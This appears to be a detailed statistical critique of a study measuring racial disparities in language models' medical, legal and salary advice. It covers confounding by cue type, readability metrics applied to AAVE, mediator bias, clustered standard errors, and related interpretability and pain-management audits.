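In a least squares fit, the error and the remainder are both uncorrelated with *B*. The last line is therefore exactly the regression without the grade, and its coefficient for a guess of Black is *b* + *c* × *d*. The same holds when all the regressions include cued race and prompt fixed effects, except that *d* then comes from comparing versions of the same question with the same cued race.

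For LLaMA, the coefficient is 0.0807 without the grade and 0.0498 with it, and *c* is −0.0125:

0.0807 = 0.0498 − 0.0125 × *d*,

so *d* is about −2.5. With the question and the cued race held fixed, the prompts LLaMA labels Black score about two and a half grades lower than those it labels White.

The data give little support for the idea that Black people write in simpler language and that this makes LLaMA more likely both to guess that the writer is Black and to recommend seeing a doctor.

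### Why the Black-labelled prompts are easier to read

The same calculation gives nearly the same answer for groups of prompts unrelated to how Black people write.

| Group of health prompts | Compared with | Implied difference in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black by LLaMA | Labelled White by LLaMA | −2.5 |
| Labelled Black by OLMo2 | Labelled White by OLMo2 | −2.5 |
| No cued race | White-cued | −2.6 |
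| Labelled Black by GPT-5.2 | Labelled White by GPT-5.2 | −0.5 |

The OLMo2 and GPT-5.2 figures are less precise than the others because the coefficients without the grade are available only to three decimal places. For OLMo2, the difference could be from −2.3 to −2.6.

OLMo2's result is the most informative because the model labels a user Black only when the memory line identifies the user as Black, and the researchers wrote that line. The prompts in this group are easier to read by as much as LLaMA's, even though no Black user's writing is involved. The prompts with no cued race, which consist of the bare question and four statements of the user's gender, are also easier to read, at 2.6 grades below the White-cued prompts.

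These groups all contain few or no conversations, while conversations make up about 40 percent of the prompts they are compared with. A group without conversations will score lower whoever its users are supposed to be. The GPT-5.2 results also fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 answers Unknown for most prompts with weak cues, so its White group probably contains far fewer conversations than LLaMA's, and its Black and White groups differ by only about half a grade.

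The average changes in grade for each cue, combined with the mix of cues in each group, predict differences of only 1.0 to 1.3 grades for LLaMA, OLMo2 and the prompts with no cued race, about half of what the regressions imply. But the averages pool all three subjects, and the health questions are probably shorter than the legal and salary ones, so a conversation would make up more of the text in a health prompt and raise its grade further. The shortfall is also about the same for all three groups, which suggests a problem with the averages rather than a difference specific to the prompts that LLaMA labels Black.

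Controlling for readability reduces the gap from 8.1 to 5.0 points. If Black users wrote in a simpler style and LLaMA gave them different advice because of it, that difference would be part of the racial disparity, and the control would hide it. The AAVE prompts suggest how large this effect could be. They score 0.65 grades lower, which at 1.25 points per grade would produce 0.8 points more Yes answers. The control removes 3.1 points, so most of the drop more likely comes from a difference between prompts with and without a conversation.

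### What a control for the kind of cue would show

Adding a control for the kind of cue would be the direct way to settle the question. Tonneau and colleagues recommend controlling for irrelevant features that come with cues, but report no regression with such controls on the full data.

Readability is a poor substitute for a control for how the prompt signals race. It separates conversations from the other prompts fairly well, but explicit statements and names differ by only about 0.4 grade levels. At 1.25 points per grade level, controlling for readability adjusts for only about half a point of difference between them. If LLaMA answers Yes several points more often after an explicit statement than after a name, nearly all of that difference stays in the inferred-race coefficient.

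Prompts that state the user's race suggest that some of it does. For these prompts, the third regression predicts a gap of 5.4 points at the same grade (5.0 for the guess and 0.4 for the cue). The extra syllables in "African American" would lower this only slightly, so the predicted gap is still about twice the largest gap consistent with LLaMA's actual answers, which is 2.5 points.

If controlling for the kind of cue brought the coefficient close to zero, the gap would be a difference between kinds of cue that happened to be correlated with LLaMA's guesses about race. If the coefficient stayed near 5 points, LLaMA's guess would predict its advice even among prompts with the same kind of cue. That would be much stronger evidence of a link with race, and the next step would be to check which names LLaMA labels Black and whether those names also suggest age or class.

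The control would also show whether readability itself matters. The readability coefficient comes largely from comparing prompts that include a conversation with prompts that don't, and a conversation also adds a change of subject, a chatbot's reply and much more text. Among prompts that all include a conversation, those that are harder to read might get no fewer Yes answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic was the best predictor of advice after a conversation. They measured readability separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's, but across all their features they found no clear pattern in whose text mattered more.

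### Adding five more features of the text

A single readability score is a crude summary of a text, so Tonneau and colleagues repeated the regressions with five more features. Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Syntactic depth counts the layers of grammatical dependence in a sentence, such as clauses within clauses. The sentiment score runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the politeness score comes from a list of polite expressions. The fifth is length in words. The averages again pool all three subjects.

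| Feature | No cue | Names | Explicit statements | AAVE | PRISM conversations | Zhang and colleagues' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 42 | 48 | 49 | 42 | 182 | 288 |
| Lexical variety | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Syntactic depth | 5.01 | 5.02 | 5.02 | 4.86 | 5.91 | 6.23 |
| Sentiment | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | +0.93 | +0.99 |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

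Adding these features lowers LLaMA's inferred-race coefficient for health from 6.1 to 4.1 points. The starting figure is 6.1, not the 5.0 in the main results, because the researchers re-estimated the third regression for this comparison. They warn that re-estimates may differ marginally, but this one is more than a fifth higher, and they don't explain why. OLMo2's coefficient goes from −0.8 to −0.5 points and GPT-5.2's from 0.0 to 1.1, and neither new estimate is statistically significant.

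Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the link between inferred race and the answers is not an artefact of readability. That is fair for LLaMA's health answers, where two thirds of the gap remains. But the five features, like the grade, are almost identical for names and explicit statements. The regression can therefore adjust thoroughly for conversations and still hardly distinguish a user called Tyrone from one described as "a Black male". The remaining 4.1 points could still be a difference between those two formats.

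LLaMA's legal answers show how far a gap can shrink when the same controls are added. The coefficient is 9.4 points with cued race included and 4.2 once readability is added. The five extra features reduce it from a re-estimated 4.1 points to 0.4, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. An apparently large advantage for users labelled Black almost disappears, even without a control for the kind of cue. The health gap has shrunk less, but the legal result is a reason not to treat 4.1 points as the final figure.

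### The AAVE prompts on their own

The separate regression on the 4,440 AAVE health prompts avoids mixing different kinds of cue. But it has no prompt fixed effects, so LLaMA's 6.1-point gap may come from differences between symptoms. The gap is significant at the 5 percent level but not the 1 percent level, which is modest evidence given that the same analysis covers three models and three subjects.

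The salary results suggest that the missing fixed effects are a serious problem. Among AAVE prompts, without fixed effects, LLaMA recommends salaries $11,057 lower when it labels the user Black, but in the full dataset, with fixed effects, it recommends salaries $427 higher. A likely explanation is that LLaMA labels users Black more often for lower-paying jobs. If its labels depend on the job in salary questions, they may well depend on the symptom in health questions.

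The readability coefficient supports the same conclusion. Among the AAVE health prompts, each additional grade level is associated with 10 points fewer Yes answers from LLaMA, eight times the drop in the full dataset. For OLMo2 and GPT-5.2, the coefficient changes from slightly positive in the full dataset to −2.2 and −4.5 points. Without fixed effects, the grade level partly measures what the question is about. A question about the emergency room scores higher than one about the doctor because "emergency" is a long word, and there are medical reasons to answer Yes to it less often.

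The other models don't confirm LLaMA's 6.1-point estimate. GPT-5.2's estimate for health is −2.4 points and not significant, and OLMo2 has no estimate because it labels almost none of the AAVE prompts Black.

The researchers could run a better test with the data they already have. Every AAVE prompt has an SAE version with the same symptom and question. Subtracting LLaMA's answer to the SAE version from its answer to the AAVE version would remove whatever the symptom contributes to both. The researchers could then check whether the difference is larger for the prompts that LLaMA labels Black.

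### Readability scores for a dialect they were not built for

Tonneau and colleagues caution that their readability and syntax tools rely on SAE and may understate the complexity of other varieties, including AAVE. For example, the weights in the Flesch–Kincaid grade come from the Navy study, which used passages from official manuals in standard English. They describe how sentence length and syllables relate to difficulty in that kind of text, and the study did not test them on AAVE. An average difference of 0.65 grades is also small compared with the errors the formula made even on the manuals.

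The formula also ignores grammar. In AAVE, "done" before a verb marks an action as completed, and someone who doesn't know the dialect may misunderstand it. But the formula gives "I done had" the same score as "I have had".

In other cases, the formula gives different grades to sentences that hardly differ in difficulty. AAVE speakers can leave out "is", so that "My stomach is hurting" becomes "My stomach hurting". Dropping this one-syllable word shortens the sentence but raises the average number of syllables per word from 1.5 to 1.67. The grade rises from 3.7 to 5.2, although an AAVE speaker would not need another year and a half of school to understand the sentence.

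Measuring syntactic depth has a related problem, because it relies on a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. A parser trained on SAE may mistake "done" for the main verb of "I done had" and get the structure wrong. The lower average depth of the AAVE prompts, 4.86 against 5.01, could therefore reflect simpler sentences or parsing errors.

These errors hardly affect the main regressions, because so few of the health prompts are in AAVE. They matter more for the regression on AAVE alone, where the grade is the only control. A more basic problem is that the grade is based on how hard Navy recruits find a text, while the reader here is LLaMA. Neplenbroek and colleagues included perplexity in their regressions, which is closer to measuring difficulty for LLaMA because it measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a model trained mostly on standard English,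 perplexity would probably be higher for "I done had" than for "I have had", even though both have the same number of syllables.

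## Whether inferred race explains the answers, and how certain the estimates are

Even after the regression controls for readability and five other text features, LLaMA-3.1 8B answers Yes about 4 points more often when it labels the user Black. Tonneau and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the models' answers follow the models' own guesses about race more closely than the cues. That may be true of LLaMA, but the regressions can't establish it, because a guess and an answer can be correlated without one explaining the other. The published standard errors also make the estimates look much more precise than they are.

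### What the claim requires

Getting from the coefficients to the claim takes four premises:

- The label a model gives on request reflects what it makes of the user when it answers the health question.
- With the guess and the cue in the same regression, the guess has the larger coefficient.
- A larger coefficient means that the answers follow that variable more closely.
- Nothing else in the prompt affects both the guess and the answer.

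It is hard to check whether the race label reflects anything the model uses when it gives advice. The label comes from a separate request that pushes the model to choose between Black and White, and a model can answer a question about weight loss without inferring anyone's race. At temperature 1, the label is also partly random. Random errors in the labels would usually shrink the gap, though, so they don't explain LLaMA's gap.

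Inferred race has the larger coefficient for some models but not for others. The table gives the health coefficients in percentage points, first from the regression with readability and then from the regression that adds five more features.

| Model | Guessed Black | Cued Black | Guessed Black, more features | Cued Black, more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | +5.0 | +0.4 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
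| OLMo2-7B | −0.8 | +0.03 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

Only LLaMA's guess has the larger coefficient in both regressions. Tonneau and colleagues point out that, with the extra features included, the guess has the larger coefficient wherever it is statistically significant. It is significant in four of the nine combinations of model and subject, and only one of those four is a health result. A coefficient generally has to be large to be significant, so looking only at the significant ones favours the guess.

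Even for LLaMA, comparing 5.0 with 0.4 exaggerates the difference, because the cued-race coefficient averages over names, conversations, dialect and explicit statements, whose effects don't all go in the same direction. Black-cued health prompts get more Yes answers than White-cued ones with at least one type of cue, and fewer with at least one other. The 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, so these are probably real differences that cancel out in the average.

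The two variables also vary by different amounts. The cue divides the prompts almost evenly, while LLaMA labels only 1.3 to 4 percent of them Black, depending on which of the earlier estimates is right. One way to adjust for this is to multiply each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the cue and 0.11 to 0.19 for the guess. That gives 0.2 points for the cue and 0.6 to 1.0 for the guess. The figure for the guess is still larger, but by a factor of three to five instead of thirteen.

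### The guess lies between the cue and the answer

A mediator is a variable that carries the effect of one thing on to another. If LLaMA's advice responds to race, the path looks like this:

name or other cue → impression of the user's race → Yes or No

The label stands in for the middle step. Once the regression includes the label, the cue's coefficient measures only the part of the cue's effect that doesn't pass through it.

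Suppose a model labels 90 percent of Black-cued users and no White-cued users as Black, and answers Yes 8 percentage points more often to anyone it labels Black. Replacing a White-cued name with a Black-cued one then raises the yes rate by 7.2 points. But a regression on both the cue and the label gives 8 points for the label and zero for the cue. The zero doesn't mean that the name has no effect, since changing the name produced the whole 7.2-point difference.

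The right measure of whether Black-cued users get different advice is therefore the total effect of the cue, estimated without controlling for inferred race. For LLaMA, that effect is probably under one percentage point.

Economists call a variable a bad control if including it distorts the estimate they want. Controlling for a mediator can do this by hiding part of an effect or by creating an apparent effect where none exists. For example, a hypothetical model might base its advice only on the income a name suggests, not on race. When asked to guess the user's race, it answers "Black" only for Black-cued names that also suggest a low income.

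| Cued race | Income the name suggests | Guess | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Low | Black | 90% |
| Black | Higher | White | 80% |
| White | Low | White | 90% |
| White | Higher | White | 80% |

If the four kinds of name are equally common, Black-cued and White-cued users both get a Yes 85 percent of the time, so there is no racial gap. A regression with the guess and the cue nevertheless gives

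yes rate = 0.85 + 0.10 × (guessed Black) − 0.05 × (cued Black).

Income differences produce both coefficients, the apparent 10-point advantage for users the model takes to be Black and the apparent 5-point disadvantage for other Black-cued users. Among the Black-cued names, the model infers that the low-income ones are Black, so the remaining higher-income names are compared with White-cued names of mixed incomes.

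LLaMA's legal answers have the same pattern of signs. With both the guess and the cue in the regression, the coefficients are +9.4 points for a guess of Black and −2.0 points for a Black cue. A model can produce this pattern without responding to race at all, though that doesn't prove that income or something like it is responsible.

### What else leads LLaMA to answer Black

Real names carry information about class, and the people Gaddis surveyed were more likely to see a name as Black if it was common in less educated Black families. If LLaMA has picked up the same association, the names it labels Black will suggest a lower income than the Black-cued names it labels White, much as in the invented example.

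Names also suggest age. LLaMA's recall is more than twice as high on the list from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, which has names like Jamarion and Tayvion, as on the list from Tzioumis, which has names like Mable and Roosevelt. There are reasonable medical grounds for sending an 80-year-old to the doctor sooner than a 20-year-old. If LLaMA treats Mable as elderly and labels her White, age would shrink the gap by inferred race, so hidden differences like this can make the gap look smaller or larger.

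In conversations, the likely confounder is topic. Panda and colleagues found that topic affects LLaMA's racial labels, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it affects medical advice. If a topic made both a Black label and a Yes more likely, the label and the answer would be correlated regardless of who the user was.

Tonneau and colleagues could examine this with data they already have. For each Black-cued name, they could calculate how often LLaMA labels the user Black and how often it answers Yes, then check whether the two rates rise together among names of similar class and age. They could do the same for conversations on similar topics, but that check would be weaker because only 200 conversations are by Black users.

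### OLMo2 and the AAVE prompts

OLMo2's answers shift when the wording changes from Standard American English to AAVE, even though it labels at most a few of the 14,440 AAVE prompts across the three subjects as Black. A cue can therefore change the answers without leading the model to guess Black.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that dialect affects the models partly through linguistic form and partly as a signal of race, and that the second effect depends on whether a model infers race from AAVE. By that reasoning, OLMo2 responds only to form. But OLMo2 often fails to answer "Black" even when the prompt states it explicitly, so the absence of that label is weak evidence that the model doesn't associate AAVE with Black speakers. The AAVE result shows that the answers can change without the label, but not whether race contributes to the change.

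A model that is worse at recognising race can be more biased. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, a predecessor of LLaMA-3.1 8B, so that it represented the words "black" and "white" more explicitly as races. This reduced the model's implicit bias, as did fine-tuning it to be more aware of race. Their tests were not medical, but the results are a reason not to assume that models are more biased if they answer "Black" more often when asked about race.

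### Changing race inside a model

Researchers can alter the numbers an open-weight model computes while processing text and see whether its answer changes. This test gives much better evidence of cause than a regression on labels.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-7B-Instruct, an earlier relative of OLMo2-7B, the sentence "The patient is Black." and saved the activations (the numbers the network computes) for the last word. They doubled these activations, pasted them into the model's processing of hospital notes about patients with anxiety, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. They then repeated this with "White". Over 1,000 notes and four wordings of the question, the model answered Yes 8.25 points more often with the Black activations than with the White ones, give or take 5.8 points.

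A representation of race can therefore change a medical answer, but the size of the effect varied a lot with the wording. When the researchers stated the patient's race in the prompt, the difference was 4.3 points. They also found race harder to locate than gender. Changing one layer of the network was enough to switch an imaginary patient's gender, while race was spread over several layers.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used a more selective tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, or latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers can see which text activates a latent. They can also strengthen the latent or switch it off, convert the result back into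 ordinary activations and continue running the model.

Ahsan and Wallace applied SAEs with about 16,000 latents to two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They looked for latents that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a White patient, although only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a latent active on "African-American". The 2B latent was also active on incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use, and the 9B latent had similar associations.

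The researchers then turned this latent up while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of Yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Turning up a latent for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the 2B model and +9 in the 9B model. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race.

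These effects are very large, but they probably overstate the influence of race. Ahsan and Wallace chose a strength for the latent that produced many Yes answers while keeping the text fluent, which favours large effects. The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so turning it up may make a patient seem violent directly, rather than through race. The comparison with White patients is also uneven, because the latent for Black patients came from the middle layers and the latents for White patients came from later ones. The researchers used later layers because the middle-layer latents for "white" responded to any use of the word, as in "white blood cell".

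Their second experiment is more relevant to ordinary medical advice. They wrote the patient's race into hospital notes and pain cases, then compared the models' answers for otherwise identical Black and White patients. The table gives the racial difference in log-odds, where a positive number means more Yes answers for Black patients. The last column shows how much the model's overall leaning towards Yes or No weakened when they switched off all the latents they had linked to race (seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model).

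| Question | Model | Racial difference | Effect of switching off race latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of cocaine abuse? | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| At risk of gestational hypertension? | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| At risk of uterine fibroids? | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Offer pain medication? | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Offer pain medication? | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

When the yes rate is around 50 percent, 0.51 is a difference of about 12 percentage points, and 0.15 is a little under 4. All five differences were statistically significant. Switching off the race latents reduced the difference by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for hypertension, and did not change the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five cases, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

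The models gave different answers by race, but the latents most clearly linked to race accounted for little of that difference. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks race may be dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. If something similar is true of LLaMA, a name like Tyquan could affect its race label and its advice through largely separate routes. However, the evidence comes from two Gemma models and one hospital's records, and the researchers would not have switched off any latent they failed to link to race.

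Hu and colleagues have done half of the experiment needed to settle whether inferred race explains LLaMA-3.1 8B's answers. They gave the model hospital notes containing only indirect clues to a patient's origins, and it labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. When they reversed the activity of neurons tied to explicit racial terms, it correctly labelled about 80 percent of the patients it had previously got wrong. They did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. The other half of the experiment would be to make the same change while LLaMA answers the health questions, measuring whether its yes rate changes.

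Such an experiment would need a control, because steering a model in almost any direction may change some answers. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) includes a good one. Steering a model along the difference between Black and White names turned many approvals into denials, far more than steering it along the difference between two names from the same racial group did. The effect was therefore not just a reaction to any change of name.

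### How many independent observations there are

The regression on LLaMA's health answers has 4,551,000 rows, and the coefficient for inferred Black has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. That would be about right if the rows were independent observations, but they combine 4,440 questions, made from 185 symptoms, with about 560 different names, 400 conversations and 23 explicit statements. Asking 4,440 questions after one conversation measures the model's answers after that conversation precisely, but gives almost no information about its answers after other conversations.

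The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which treats rows that share a conversation, a name or a symptom as a group whose errors may be related. The uncertainty then depends largely on the number of groups and how much they differ. Prompt fixed effects are not a substitute for clustering, because one conversation can still shift the answers to thousands of questions. The published standard errors are about what the ordinary formula gives without clustering.

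A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for cued race. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the yes rate after two individual conversations could differ by up to 50 points, so suppose that conversations typically move it by 5 points in either direction. With 200 conversations by Black users and 200 by White users, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of

5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.5 points.

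Conversations make up 39 percent of the cued prompts, so they alone would give the cued-race coefficient a standard error of about 0.2 points, ten times the published 0.02. LLaMA's coefficient for a Black cue is 0.2 points in one regression and 0.4 in another. With a standard error that large, neither would be clearly different from zero.

The coefficient for inferred Black may depend on even fewer groups. OLMo2 answers Black only for explicit statements, which come in 11 phrasings, so its tens of thousands of "inferred Black" rows repeat at most 11 short lines. If the yes rate typically varied by 2 points between phrasings, the standard error would be about 0.6 points (2 / √11), and OLMo2's gap of −0.8 points could easily be due to chance. LLaMA's group probably consists mostly of the same 11 phrasings, but its gap of 5 points would still be far from zero. LLaMA's gap would therefore probably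 remain statistically significant with clustered standard errors, although clustering can't show whether the gap is due to race or to the kind of cue.

Running the models again with new seeds measures only how much the answers vary when the prompts stay the same. Averaged over all subjects and cues, the Black/White outcome ratio had a standard deviation of 0.002 across LLaMA's three seeds and 0.015 across OLMo2's. A different set of names and conversations could change the results by much more.

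*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, includes more of these checks. It compares only answers to the same case with the same seed. It uses bootstrap intervals, which come from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data, and permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to measure how large a gap chance alone produces. It also corrects for the number of comparisons and compares each gap with the model's ordinary variation from run to run. However, one part of the audit has only six cases, and statistical tests can't make them representative of medicine.

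### The same coefficient with and without stars

Tonneau and colleagues mark a coefficient with one star if its p-value is below 0.05 and three if it is below 0.001. Some coefficients have different numbers of stars in different tables. OLMo2's health gap of −0.8 points has three stars in the detailed regression but none in the summary table, which reports the same estimate from the same specification before adding five more text features.

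A coefficient without a star is less than about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which puts a lower limit on its standard error. The table compares this limit with the standard error in the detailed regressions.

| Coefficient for inferred Black | Detailed regression | Its standard error | Starting value in the summary table, no star | Standard error must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, health | −0.8 points | 0.06 points | −0.8 points | 0.38 points |
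| OLMo2, salary | $339 | $28.50 | $339 | $173 |
| LLaMA, salary | $427 | $18.50 | $459 | $234 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | $1,239 | $78.50 | $1,239 | $632 |

The standard errors behind the summary table are at least six to twelve times as large. Clustering or a much smaller sample would have that effect, but the researchers give no reason for the change when they describe the comparison.

Significance stars are also missing for cued race. In the detailed table, LLaMA's coefficient for a Black cue on health questions has three stars, both at 0.2 points and at 0.4 points with readability added. In the summary table, it is 0.2 points with no star. The extra text features could explain some of this difference, since the regression behind the summary figure includes them. They can't explain the missing stars in the table above, because those coefficients come from before the features were added.

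LLaMA's health gap has three stars for statistical significance in both tables. OLMo2's is significant only with the smaller standard errors, and GPT-5.2's isn't significant in either table once readability is included. If the larger standard errors are more accurate, as the calculation with 11 phrasings suggests, only LLaMA's answers to health questions differ clearly by inferred race.

### The estimates in two versions of the paper

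LLaMA's estimates also changed between the January 2026 version and the later one. The table gives the health coefficients in percentage points, relative to a guess of White.

| Guess | Version | Inferred race alone | With cued race | With cued race and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | January 2026 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Black | Later | 8.2 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Unknown | January 2026 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
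| Unknown | Later | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Each coefficient for a guess of Black moved by about one point, or roughly 12 of its published standard errors. The change also makes readability seem more important, since adding it as a control removes 17 percent of the gap in the January version and 38 percent in the later one.

For the later version, Tonneau and colleagues extended the race guesses and the regressions from LLaMA to all three models. They also added the five extra text features, the regression on AAVE prompts alone and the repeated runs of GPT-5.2. They describe the check of the AAVE translations in more detail, reporting that the reviewer corrected two of 546 translated phrases before any model received them. The recall and precision of LLaMA's guesses and the average readability grades for each cue are identical in the two versions. In the appendix that presents the regressions,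 they give no reason for the new coefficients.

The later version also contains the re-estimate of 6.1 points from the summary table. The published estimates of the gap at equal readability, for the same model and specification, are therefore 5.9, 5.0 and 6.1 points. The standard error of 0.08 implies a margin of about 0.16 points either way, but a range of 5 to 6 points describes the regression results more fairly.

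## Evidence from other signals of race and other medical tasks

A chat model can seem to favour different groups depending on how researchers signal race. Tonneau and colleagues calculated a Black/White outcome ratio for each cue. On health questions, two of their three models answered Yes more often to Black-cued users than to White-cued users with some cues, and less often with others. Audits of other medical tasks also show mixed results. Most of the racial differences are small, and several favour Black patients.

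### The ratio for each cue

The table gives the lowest and highest ratios for health questions. For each cue, a model can favour Black users, favour White users, or treat them equally. The last column gives the number of cues whose result differs from the majority result for that model.

| Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Direction reverses between cues | Cues that disagree with the majority |
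|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.983 | 1.025 | Yes | 1 of 8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.001 | 1.075 | No | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 | Yes | 5 of 8 |

A reversal means that two cues put a model on opposite sides of 1 and their 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap.

The results differ most between cues for GPT-5.2. At its yes rates of 72 to 92 percent, the first cue's ratio of 1.077 is a gap of about 6 percentage points, and the second cue's ratio of 0.993 is a gap of about half a point in the other direction. A researcher who used only the first cue would report that the model tells about 60 more Black users per thousand to see a doctor, while one who used only the second would report about five fewer.

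OLMo2 favours Black users with every cue, but the gap ranges from one nobody would notice to several points. A ratio of 1.001 is a gap of a tenth of a point at most. Tonneau and colleagues give OLMo2's dialect ratios for the three subjects as 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92. Only the range for health reaches 1.08, so the highest ratio almost certainly comes from the AAVE wording.

Names and earlier conversations tend to give ratios close to 1, while dialect and explicit statements more often show a gap. The name ratio compares a Black-cued name with a White-cued one. The dialect ratio, unlike the others, compares AAVE with the plain question in Standard American English, because a matched White dialect would also suggest a region or a class. It therefore measures the effect of writing in AAVE instead of standard English, which matters to people who write in AAVE even if the model never associates the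 dialect with race.

Across health, legal and salary questions, eight of the nine combinations of model and subject show a reversal, all except OLMo2's health answers. Individual cues disagree with the majority in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of a gap wrong that often. That conclusion overstates the problem somewhat, because a cue that shows equal treatment also counts as disagreeing when the majority favours one group. For health alone, race cues disagree with the majority in 6 of 24 cases, five of them from GPT-5.2.

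### Whether cues change the same answers

Two cues can produce the same average gap and still change the advice on different questions. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted the answers relative to those given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. The average correlation was 0.99 between lists of names, 0.92 between the two sets of conversations, and 0.84 between names and explicit statements. Conversations correlated at about 0.7 with other kinds of cue, and AAVE at about 0.49.

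The researchers take this to mean that names work consistently and dialect works differently, but random variation in the answers could produce much of the contrast. If a model ignored cues, its answers would differ between versions of a question only by chance. For each list, the researchers average across 100 Black-cued names, which removes nearly all of this randomness, but they have only one version of each question without a cue and one in AAVE.

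Let *v* be the variance due to chance in the answers to a single version. The shift for names is almost entirely the error in the no-cue baseline, so its variance is about *v*. The shift for AAVE contains the same baseline error plus an error of its own, so its variance is 2*v*. The two shifts share only the baseline error, which gives a correlation of

*v* / √(*v* × 2*v*) = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71.

In the same model, two lists of names would correlate at 0.99, which is also the published figure, so that result is no evidence that names have any effect, let alone a consistent one. The figure for AAVE is more informative. At 0.49, it is well below 0.71, so AAVE does seem to change the answers to different questions. Conversations stand out nearly as much, since their correlation with the other cues would be above 0.9 if the model ignored cues.

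### More models and longer answers

Weeber and colleagues compared cues in seven models, including LLaMA-3.1 8B, and collected more than 10 million answers. They put the user's name or an explicit description of the user in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They also used earlier conversations as cues, some written by real people and some by a language model. Their 1,666 questions include 100 medical ones from Kearney and colleagues' benchmark.

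A group's average answers were strongly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Highly explicit cues produced larger differences than subtle ones, much as in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. No cue was consistently the best substitute for a real conversation.

Weeber and colleagues use one health question to illustrate how an audit could go wrong. Gemma 3 27B answers Yes when it has no information about the user. If users state their gender in the message, it answers No to women, men and non-binary people. If the message gives a name, it answers Yes for a man's name and No for a woman's or a unisex name. After a real conversation, it answers Yes to everyone. An auditor who used only names would therefore find a gender gap on this question that would not appear with stated gender or real conversations.

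All the medical answers in that study are one word long. The only open-ended task is writing about political issues, where another model rated the stance of each text. Tonneau and colleagues also cite *Dialect vs Demographics* by Haq and Saldías (2026), which compares dialect with explicit user profiles, as evidence that open-ended answers depend on the cue too. They argue that the yes-or-no format is therefore unlikely to explain their result. This is reasonable for cues in general, but political writing is weak evidence of the advice a model would write for someone with a symptom.

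### Pain ratings and opioids

Clinicians in the United States give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical text might do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tests this by asking models to act as a physician, rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to give an opioid. The researchers varied each patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex, and compared the answers with those for a White man with the same case. They either stated race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", or gave a name instead.

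The first of their two experiments used four small open-weight models and six cases, which the researchers drafted with a language model and no clinician reviewed. No difference between patients was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But with only six cases, the experiment couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

The second experiment added 50 cases written by a clinician, taken from the Q-Pain dataset. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, since some models were run with more than one setting, such as reasoning on and off. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole experiment. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the case stated the patient's race.

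| Model | Patient | Outcome | Difference from a White man |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered | +10.3 percentage points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10.0 percentage points |
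| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.16 |
| Beam 501B | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.17 |

All six results run opposite to the human disparity. Their number is about what chance would produce. The researchers applied the weaker correction to 102 sets of seven comparisons on the Q-Pain cases. At the 5 percent level, up to five sets would contain a false positive, and the six results come from five sets. Chance explains less well why all six are positive and for Black patients, because each set also included Hispanic and Asian patients and White women.

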